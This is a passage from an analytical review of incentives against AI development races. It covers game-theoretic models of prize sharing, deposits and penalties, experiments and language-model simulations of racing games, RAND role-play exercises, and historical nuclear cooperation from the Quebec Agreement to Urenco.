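A developer that deploys first expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = −0.2. The other gets nothing from the AI but shares the risk of catastrophe, so it expects −1. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, which would leave each with 0. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy prefers −0.2 to −1, so it tries to go first. Tan calls the range of values of the AI for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from about 1.1 to 2.2. A worse catastrophe would widen the region. As in RAND's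 model of two countries, it wouldn't deter a developer whose rival is about to deploy, because both would suffer the catastrophe anyway.

Now let the winner give the loser a share.

| Loser's share of the prize | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from coming second | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −1.0 | First |
| 22% | −0.6 | −0.6 | Equal |
| 33% | −0.8 | −0.4 | Second |

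Any share above 22 percent turns this race into restraint, because neither developer wants to be the one that deploys. A more valuable AI is more tempting, so it takes a larger share. The two developers together gain from deployment only once the AI is worth more than about 3.3. To prevent deployment at every value below that, the loser's share must be at least

expected loss from catastrophe ÷ (cost of deployment + 2 × expected loss).

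The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the loser's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. With that share, an AI worth 4 would still be deployed, for a gain of 0.4 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the loser's share would have to be 48 percent. If the loss stayed at 10 but the AI were 99 percent safe, 8 percent would be enough.

With an even split, the loser gets as much as the winner without paying for deployment, so each may wait for the other to deploy even when the AI is safe enough to use. Tan accepts that risk, arguing that the world can recover from a delay but not from global ruin.

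RAND's model needs less sharing than Tan's to encourage restraint. In RAND's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the winner gets 100 points and the loser 40. Moving a little over 13 points from winner to loser turns this into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but both may still race out of mistrust. Tan's larger share removes the incentive to deploy first even if the rival is about to deploy.

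Tan's result assumes that a developer gains nothing in safety by waiting, because its rival would deploy an equally risky AI. If waiting made a catastrophe less likely, a smaller share might be enough. But developers often think their rivals are less careful than themselves, which raises the share needed. If each believes that its own AI is 90 percent safe and its rival's only 80 percent, then at a value of 2 the share needed to hold them back rises from 22 to 53 percent, because each believes that going first makes a catastrophe less likely. It may be cheaper to convince developers that their rivals are careful than to pay them enough to overcome that fear.

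Tan suggests sharing the prize through a treaty that redistributes the winner's gains, a form of the windfall clause proposed in a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Paying the public may be fairer, but it restrains the competitors less than paying the rival the same amount. Each percentage point of the prize paid to the rival narrows the gap between first and second place by two points, since the winner loses one and the loser gains one, while a point paid to the public narrows it by only one. In the example, a pledge to the public would have to be 44 percent of the prize to have the same effect on the race as a pledge of 22 percent to the rival.

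Enforcement is the harder problem, because the prize in Tan's model includes decisive power over everyone else, and a winner with that much power could ignore the treaty. Cross-shareholdings would help somewhat, because they transfer ownership before anyone has won. If two companies each held a third of the other, the loser would already own a third of the winner. But the shares would only help if the winner still obeyed the courts, and they would also give the companies less reason to compete on price. The United States and China seem unlikely to swap a third of their AI industries.

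States could instead receive guaranteed access to the leader's AI if they stay out of the race. Providing access reveals less than transferring know-how, but the leader can cut it off, and by then the other state may have no programme to revive. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on American strategy, argues that a state asked to give up an advanced AI programme may want power as well as benefits, including security capabilities or a say in how the leader's systems are used. That seems right for any state that fears domination more than it wants income. A small state with no prospect of building frontier AI would probably settle for much less, but keeping it out does little to slow the race.

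Tan also proposes a deposit, which a developer forfeits if it deploys an AI without independent safety certification. The developer has to pay in advance because nobody would be left to collect the money after the worst kind of catastrophe. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, or 20 in the example, and concedes that this is impossible for a global disaster. But that calculation assumes the developer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes in words, a developer that skips certification loses its deposit whether or not anything goes wrong, so a deposit of 2 has the same effect. That deposit still might not deter a developer that expects to gain total dominance by winning.

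### A matchmaker that charges for speed

Companies could also gain from working together, for example by pooling data or computing power. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that such deals are rare because it costs too much to find a partner with the right assets, agree who owns the results, draw up a contract without revealing secrets and check that the other side complies. Kapelko proposes an intermediary that would specialize in these tasks, charge a fee for the danger the deals create and spend the money on safety research. (A Pigouvian tax is one set equal to the harm an activity does to others.)

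Kapelko takes Tan's formula for how safety improves with research. After *τ* years, the chance that an AI is safe is

1 − e^(−*λτ*),

where *λ* is the speed of safety learning. If *λ* is 0.1, five years of research give a 39 percent chance and ten years give 63 percent. Tan keeps *λ* fixed, but in Kapelko's version the fees raise it:

*λ*(*t*) = *λ*₀ + *αR*(*t*).

*R* is the total collected so far, and *α* is how much faster each unit of money makes safety learning. Suppose a steady flow of deals raises *λ* by 0.05 a year. It then climbs from 0.1 to 0.35 in five years. To find the chance of safety, *λτ* in the first formula has to be replaced by the sum of *λ* over the whole period, which is 1.125. The chance after five years is then 68 percent instead of 39. (Kapelko sometimes applies the latest *λ* to all five years, which would give 83 percent, and acknowledges that this shortcut is too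 optimistic.)

Without the fee, the same deals are dangerous because partners that pool their resources deploy sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. If a deal moves deployment from year five to year four and *λ* stays at 0.1, the chance that the AI is safe drops from 39 to 33 percent. If a catastrophe costs 10, the expected damage rises by about 0.6. The matchmaker should charge roughly this amount, which is the safety lost per year multiplied by the cost of a catastrophe and the years saved. With the fund, an AI deployed in year four has a 55 percent chance of being safe, compared with 39 percent for one deployed in year five without the fund.

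It isn't clear that the companies would pay. The fee has to be lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko assumes that the gains to large companies far exceed any reasonable fee. But a fee that covers the expected harm grows with the size of the catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is global, the fee may exceed the value of every deal. There would then be no deals and no fund. A lower fee would raise money but cover only part of the harm, and the matchmaker would encourage deals that high costs now prevent.

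The money could also speed up the race, since some safety research makes AI more capable. Kapelko derives a critical share for this leakage, above which arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. Even below that share, expanding the scheme eventually becomes harmful. Quadrupling the money roughly halves the time safety research needs, but the leaked part can cut the time until a dangerous AI to as little as a quarter. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results show little correlation with general capability scores. In this model, a poorly funded matchmaker that chooses its projects well does more good than a well-funded one that chooses them badly.

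The scheme also depends on the loser already getting some share of the prize. With Tan's costs of 1 for deployment and 10 for a catastrophe, if the loser gets a third of the prize, the suicide region closes once the AI is 90 percent safe. If the loser gets a tenth, the AI has to be almost 99 percent safe. In a winner-takes-all race, where the loser gets nothing, the region never closes completely, so the matchmaker could make deployment safer but couldn't end the pressure to deploy too early.

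A company that meets a partner through the matchmaker could avoid the fee by dealing with that partner directly next time. Kapelko proposes excluding companies that do this from future deals, which is a serious threat when there are only a few possible partners. The law may also discourage deals. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies even from joint safety testing, and pooling data and computing power to build better products seems harder to defend. Kapelko concedes that export restrictions and political hostility make deals between American and Chinese programmes unlikely. All of this is theory, and no one has measured the quantities it depends on.

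### Rewards and penalties among developers

The computer scientist The Anh Han and various co-authors study races with evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. In Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, pairs of developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A careful developer pays for safety measures and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. For *s* = 1.5, the results depend on the chance of disaster:

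| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Better for developers as a group | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

Intervention is needed only between the two boundaries, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Copying a rival's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help here because a careless developer that gets ahead takes the whole prize.

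In the model, a careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow down a careless one, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Export controls can act as a similar penalty between states. Strong penalties promote care in the middle zone even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. But where the risk is low, effective penalties can also drive out fast development that would have benefited the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

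Rewards don't cause that problem. A careful developer can speed up another careful one by sharing knowledge or staff, and this leaves the low-risk zone unchanged. Few developers give rewards, because careful rivals can accept the help without returning it, but those few still help careful development spread, as long as the help speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. In the middle zone, penalties still usually do at least as well, except when rewards are both large and very efficient. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better when it is known to be high.

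That advice suits ordinary technologies better than transformative AI. In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so carelessness can be the better choice at a 30 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the combined earnings of two careful developers, carelessness would be better overall only when the chance of disaster was below about 4 percent, rather than 33 percent. Unnecessary caution is therefore a smaller worry than the model suggests when outsiders bear most of the harm.

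Binding pledges are a possible way to avoid over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to commit to acting safely, and only those that break a commitment face sanctions. This produces good outcomes in every short-race scenario in the paper, whereas punishing all risk-taking does not. The result depends on the sanctions, so it offers little support for pledges that nobody enforces. Reckless developers can also decline to sign, which matters more when one developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

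Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, describe a "first carrot, then stick" policy that rewards cooperation until enough participants cooperate, then punishes those that don't. In general models of cooperation, this works better than rewards or penalties alone. For AI, they suggest a shared pool of knowledge and tools, open to developers with good safety records and closed to others.

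Stafford and Trager object that evolutionary models leave out strategic choice and rely on selection to eliminate unsafe developers. This objection is serious for a race among a few companies, because imitation requires many contests and time to see who did well, while a race to transformative AI might happen only once.

### Subsidies and the price of computing power

Han and colleagues' model suggests that paying for safety work can fail to make developers more careful. Once the prize is large, the cost of safety measures disappears from both boundaries in the table above, leaving only speed and risk. A grant that covers the full cost of testing therefore changes nothing if testing still takes three months. Even a grant that makes careful work faster may achieve little. If it cuts the careless developer's speed advantage from 50 to 10 percent, care still spreads only when the chance of disaster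 is above 70 percent, because any lead wins the whole prize. If it removes the advantage completely, the two developers finish together, and the careless one gains nothing from the risk it took.

Real races aren't decided by such fine margins, but a subsidy should still reduce the time that safety work takes, for instance by providing computing power reserved for testing or enough evaluators that nobody has to wait for one. It also has to add to the safety work a company already does. A company that spends $10 million on safety and receives a grant of $5 million can cut its own safety spending to $5 million and put the other $5 million into capabilities. The companies in Gan's model likewise offset part of the benefit of extra safety work by racing harder.

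Raising the price of computing power slows everyone who has to pay it, including safety researchers. If the price doubles and budgets stay the same, a company can afford half as much training and half as much testing. Whether this makes the race safer depends on whether it slows capabilities or safety research more. If halving computing power cuts capability gains by 50 percent but safety gains by only 20 percent, the higher price probably helps, but it could do harm if safety research depends more heavily on computing power.

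A government could avoid the second result by taxing computing power used for training and refunding the tax on verified safety work. Companies would then have a reason to label capability research as safety research, so inspectors would need to check what the chips were used for. A tax in only one country would also put its own developers at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

### Conditions and failure modes

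| Instrument | What it changes for a developer or state | When it can work | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in return for restraint | Makes staying out of the race more rewarding | The laggard is close enough to be a threat but too far behind to expect to win | The technology helps more states approach the frontier |
| Cash for restraint | The same, without transferring know-how | The leader has a lasting reason to keep paying | The laggard expects payments to stop and races early |
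| Share of the prize | Narrows the gap between first and second place | The share is large enough and the winner can't take it back | A dominant winner refuses to pay, or fear of a careless rival outweighs the money |
| Guaranteed access to AI | Gives states some benefits without a programme of their own | The state wants economic benefits more than power | The leader cuts off access once the state depends on it |
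| Safety deposit | Makes uncertified deployment expensive | Developers pay in advance and trust the certifier | The winner treats the lost deposit as the price of dominance |
| Matchmaker with a fee | Makes deals easier and uses the fee for safety research | Deals are worth more than the fee, and the money doesn't advance capabilities | Deals speed up the race more than the fund improves safety |
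| Penalties | Slow down careless developers | The risk is known to be high | They suppress low-risk innovation |
| Rewards | Speed up careful developers | The help adds more speed than it costs | Developers accept help without giving any |
| Binding voluntary pledges | Penalize only broken promises | Dangerous developers sign, and someone enforces the pledges | The most reckless developers stay outside |
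| Safety subsidies | Reduce the time or money that care costs | They remove most of the speed advantage of carelessness | Companies move their own money into capabilities |
| Dearer computing power | Slows training | Capability depends on computing power more than safety does | Safety research shrinks, or untaxed rivals pull ahead |

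## Experiments and simulation games on racing

Race models describe what a rational developer would do, but real people may respond to rivals differently. Some researchers have paid people to play simplified racing games, and others have asked officials and experts to act out crises over advanced AI.

### A two-player race for a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted nine rounds on average, because each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

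Players also earned a few points in each round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. At the end, the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The loser kept the points from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

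If two players always choose Safe over nine rounds, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each would earn 18 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 68, but would have a 90, 40 or 10 percent chance of keeping those points.

| Expected points over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
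|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better if both are Unsafe. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other.

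But players could change their choice every round, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and one player chooses Unsafe in just one of nine rounds, while the other always chooses Safe. The first player wins by half a step with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and expects 99.4 points instead of 59. When the smallest lead wins the whole prize, a small breach can raise a player's expected score even if choosing Unsafe every round doesn't. A pacing agreement would be open to the same small breaches if monitoring could detect only large ones.

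Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 55.8 percent at 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. They found no clear difference between the two, although the study could have missed a small one. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task weren't more likely to choose Unsafe.

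The higher figure at 10 percent is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after the first results differed from their model's predictions. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

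The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little over twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. These findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the link with the rival's last move was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

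The evidence that players take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was the opposite, with leaders taking more risk.

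If the link with the rival's last move is real, it suggests that visible restraint can encourage restraint in return. Members of company boards and cabinets may feel the same pull to match a rival. But they decide in groups, take advice and can negotiate with rivals, whereas these players spent about 20 minutes on the whole experiment and couldn't make a deal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

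The setback also differs from a catastrophe from transformative AI because a player can do better by losing the race. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who starts Safe and then copies an always Unsafe rival stays half a step behind for the whole race. That player expects 16.6 points over nine rounds, while the winner expects 11.8. If an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, losing a real race would not protect the loser from it.

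### Language models in the same race

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are cheaper to use as players than people are, so researchers could use them to predict what rival developers would do. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In the first five rounds, the AI models chose Unsafe between 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, and humans chose it 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, at 54 percent. But in a statistical model predicting players' next moves, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for humans and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A simulation can therefore match the human average without reproducing how people respond to one another,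 which a government would need to know.

The models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 also responded to the stated risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent.

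Pham and colleagues argue that a valid move doesn't prove that a model understands the game. They put 685 questions to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than most frontier systems. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The choices of the seven other models are hard to interpret because these scores don't show whether those models understood the race.

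Wording could change the results even when the rules stayed the same. When the cover story was a technology race, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under some other cover stories it did so about a third of the time. Several other models were given instructions about the executive's attitude to risk, and moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If an analyst asked a model to play a rival's board, the answer would therefore depend heavily on how the analyst described that board.

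The runs also do not test the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Pham and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models, instructions and settings they tried. The runs are more useful for finding faults in an experiment before paying people to take part than for predicting what companies will do.

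### A shared danger with a known or unknown threshold

Experiments on climate cooperation include the shared disaster that the two-player race leaves out. In a hypothetical example, ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units, at a cost of 1 per unit, to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 30. If the other nine have cut a total of 90 units, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 30, so this is another assurance game.

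Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit of cuts lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth 0.3 to the country that pays for it and 3 to all ten together. Since the unit costs 1, no country wants to pay, even though the group would gain. The countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma. If the range is narrower than 30 units, each unit lowers the chance of disaster enough to be worth more than 1 to the country that pays for it, and cooperation becomes stable again. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect, because a disaster that is equally likely to cost 20 or 40 still costs 30 on average.

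Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. When participants knew the threshold for disaster, collective action to avoid it was "virtually assured", and uncertainty about the damage made little difference. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, undermined cooperation. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they varied how uncertain the threshold was. Their theory predicted that cooperation would succeed when this uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above it, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level.

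*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold. Groups did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. AI developers are probably closer to that position, because they have no agreed odds for the capability level at which a system becomes dangerous. Groups coped better with uncertainty when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden fairly.

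These results suggest that finding out where the danger begins could encourage cooperation more than showing that a catastrophe would be worse than people think. They also show that Fudenberg and Koh's model is optimistic to assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies may find pacing harder to sustain because they can disagree about whether they have reached the threshold.

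Governments could agree on a clear line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model, and on a penalty for crossing it. But the line would work like the known threshold in the experiments only if developers expected the penalty to be enforced. It might also be in the wrong place, so that developers could comply and still build something dangerous.

Players in the climate experiments gain nothing by crossing the threshold first, but an AI developer that crosses one first may gain a great deal before any disaster happens. A known threshold may therefore be less effective at encouraging cooperation in AI development than it was in the experiments.

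### Role-play with officials and experts

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments but offer more realistic choices. Players can bargain, mislead one another, ask for intelligence or threaten force. Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018, typically has four teams representing technology companies and governments such as those of China and the United States.

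According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies usually began racing each other, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. If real companies behave this way, their public commitments are weak evidence of how much they spend on safety, and governments would need to examine their internal practices to learn more. However, players who expect AI companies to be hypocritical may act out that expectation.

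In Intelligence Rising, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The race models described earlier don't include this option. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead makes the leader more careful, but in the game it can provoke an attack. The game can't show how likely a real attack would be, since players who start a war face none of its consequences. But it suggests that a country planning to win first and be careful afterwards should consider what its rival might do in the meantime.

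RAND's exercises look more closely at decisions inside one government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

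Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Like the modelers, the participants disagreed about how much harm a catastrophe would cause and how much advantage winning would bring.

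They also wanted the government to be able to check claims about AI capabilities and to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. That ability could help cooperation or intensify the race, depending on what the government found.

The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that changing officials' beliefs would change their policy. People who already favoured a deal with China may have emphasised safety for that reason. The exercise also can't show whether China would accept a deal or keep to it, because the scenario fixed China's plan in advance and the participants discussed only the American response.

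RAND has run many such exercises. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total number of exercises in the hundreds. More sessions alone won't separate the effect of players' beliefs from the effect of their other traits. Organisers could do that by randomly giving half the groups an intelligence report that the winner's advantage would be brief, and the other half a report that it would last. If the groups told it would be brief sought a deal with China more often, that would be better evidence that beliefs about the winner's advantage drive the choice to race. Adding a Chinese team free to refuse or break the deal would also help show which offers a rival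 might accept.

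## Joint projects between states: nuclear energy, physics, satellites and space

Since 1943, governments have several times shared a powerful technology with allies or offered to share it with a rival. Their decisions had real consequences, unlike those made in an exercise. The cases are few and each has more than one plausible explanation, but they show which promises lasted after circumstances changed.

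### The Anglo-American bomb project

Britain was the first country to start a concerted atomic bomb programme, but the war left it too few resources to continue alone. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Britain then moved its experts into the American Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work.

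Scientists working on the same problems could share everything, but the countries shared information about designing, building and running large plants only when the committee thought it would help finish the bomb sooner. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, Churchill also gave up any commercial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair.

After the war, Britain decided to build its own plutonium reactors and needed the plant information that the agreement had restricted. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how they soon disagreed about what this meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up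 its wartime work at home for the joint project and was entitled to help in return. President Truman replied that he had promised to share only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It banned the exchange of information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Anyone who passed on secret atomic data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Only later international agreements approved by the Senate or Congress could override the Act, so the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact between two leaders, gave Britain no protection. Senator Brien McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that the Act would not have passed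 if senators had seen the agreement. He may have been flattering Churchill, since news of a Soviet spy ring had alarmed Congress early in 1946.

Cooperation on uranium ore lasted longer because the Americans needed something from Britain. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally, but Britain accumulated far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 a new deal gave the United States most of the ore and allowed some exchange of information in nine areas. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its say over the bomb's use.

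Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two countries began to share weapon designs again. This fits Stafford and Trager's argument that a leader keeps sharing technology only with a partner that could otherwise race. Britain had lost its ability to race when it merged its programme into the American one, and regained it by building its own weapons. But the shock of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also made Washington keener on help from any ally.

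### The plans to put the bomb under international control

While Congress was cutting off an ally's access to nuclear technology, American diplomats were preparing to offer it to the whole world, including the Soviet Union. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department, argued that inspection alone wouldn't work. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and carry out all "dangerous" activities itself, including research on atomic explosives. States could run only safe facilities, under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

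Such a monopoly would make cheating easier to recognize. If only the authority may run an enrichment plant, inspectors who find another one don't have to work out what its owner intends. However, spreading the authority's plants across countries would give less warning of a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret.

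Baruch had changed the earlier report in ways that made Soviet agreement less likely. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and wanted to remove the Security Council veto that could block it. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the whole control system was working.

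Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. If Baruch's process had broken down halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet uranium was, whereas a breakdown in Gromyko's would have left it with no bombs while the Soviet Union might still have had a secret programme. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before play began.

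Smaller steps might have left each side less exposed, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better planning could have solved the problem while one country had bombs and the other had none. They think concessions of equal value would have been easier to find if the two countries had been roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

Inspection would also have exposed the two sides unequally. Access broad enough to reassure Washington would have shown American planners where to strike the Soviet programme. The Soviets had some reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

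The veto took up much of the negotiation, although several prominent Americans thought it hardly mattered. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, whatever the Security Council decided. Time's *The Inflexibles* similarly argued that a government willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment. Baruch was right that a treaty without penalties would be weak, but removing the veto would not have created a force able to punish a great power.

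In December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto then kept the Security Council from adopting them. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November he had approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. His approval is weak evidence that he wanted a deal, because in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

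Many American officials weren't looking for a real compromise either, because they expected to stay ahead and saw little reason to trade their lead away. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Civilian help in return for inspected restraint

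The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required much less than the Baruch Plan would have. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the IAEA, founded in 1957. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear energy. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. This avoided the dispute over who should disarm first, but it made the inequality between the two groups part of the treaty.

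In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a large increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have done so. They think civilian nuclear assistance helped to persuade Egypt and Ukraine to do without them. It wasn't the only reason countries held back, since many capable countries were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally, and Ukraine received security assurances.

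The bargain failed where governments wanted a weapon badly enough. India, which never signed the treaty, carried out a nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq signed but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Each government kept what it had learned while other countries still thought its nuclear work was peaceful, or at least under control.

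### Urenco and the leak from its supply chain

In the 1960s the United States dominated the supply of enriched uranium to Western reactors. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In March 1970 they agreed to combine their work in the Treaty of Almelo, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each country gained a larger market, a share of the others' designs and a supply that didn't depend on the United States. West Germany could also enrich uranium without building a national plant, which would have alarmed its neighbours. The owners in each country held a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and a joint committee of the three governments supervised it by unanimous vote.

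The governments promised a common policy on secrecy, but each had to enforce it among its own contractors. According to David Albright's book from Simon & Schuster, a Pakistani metallurgist named Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job in May 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan later spent time at the plant in Almelo translating technical documents. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, staff caught him reading secret papers that he hadn't been asked to translate, and sent him back to Amsterdam. He left the Netherlands before Dutch intelligence got far in its investigation. By then he had compiled a list of the plant's suppliers, and Pakistan used dummy companies to buy parts from them.

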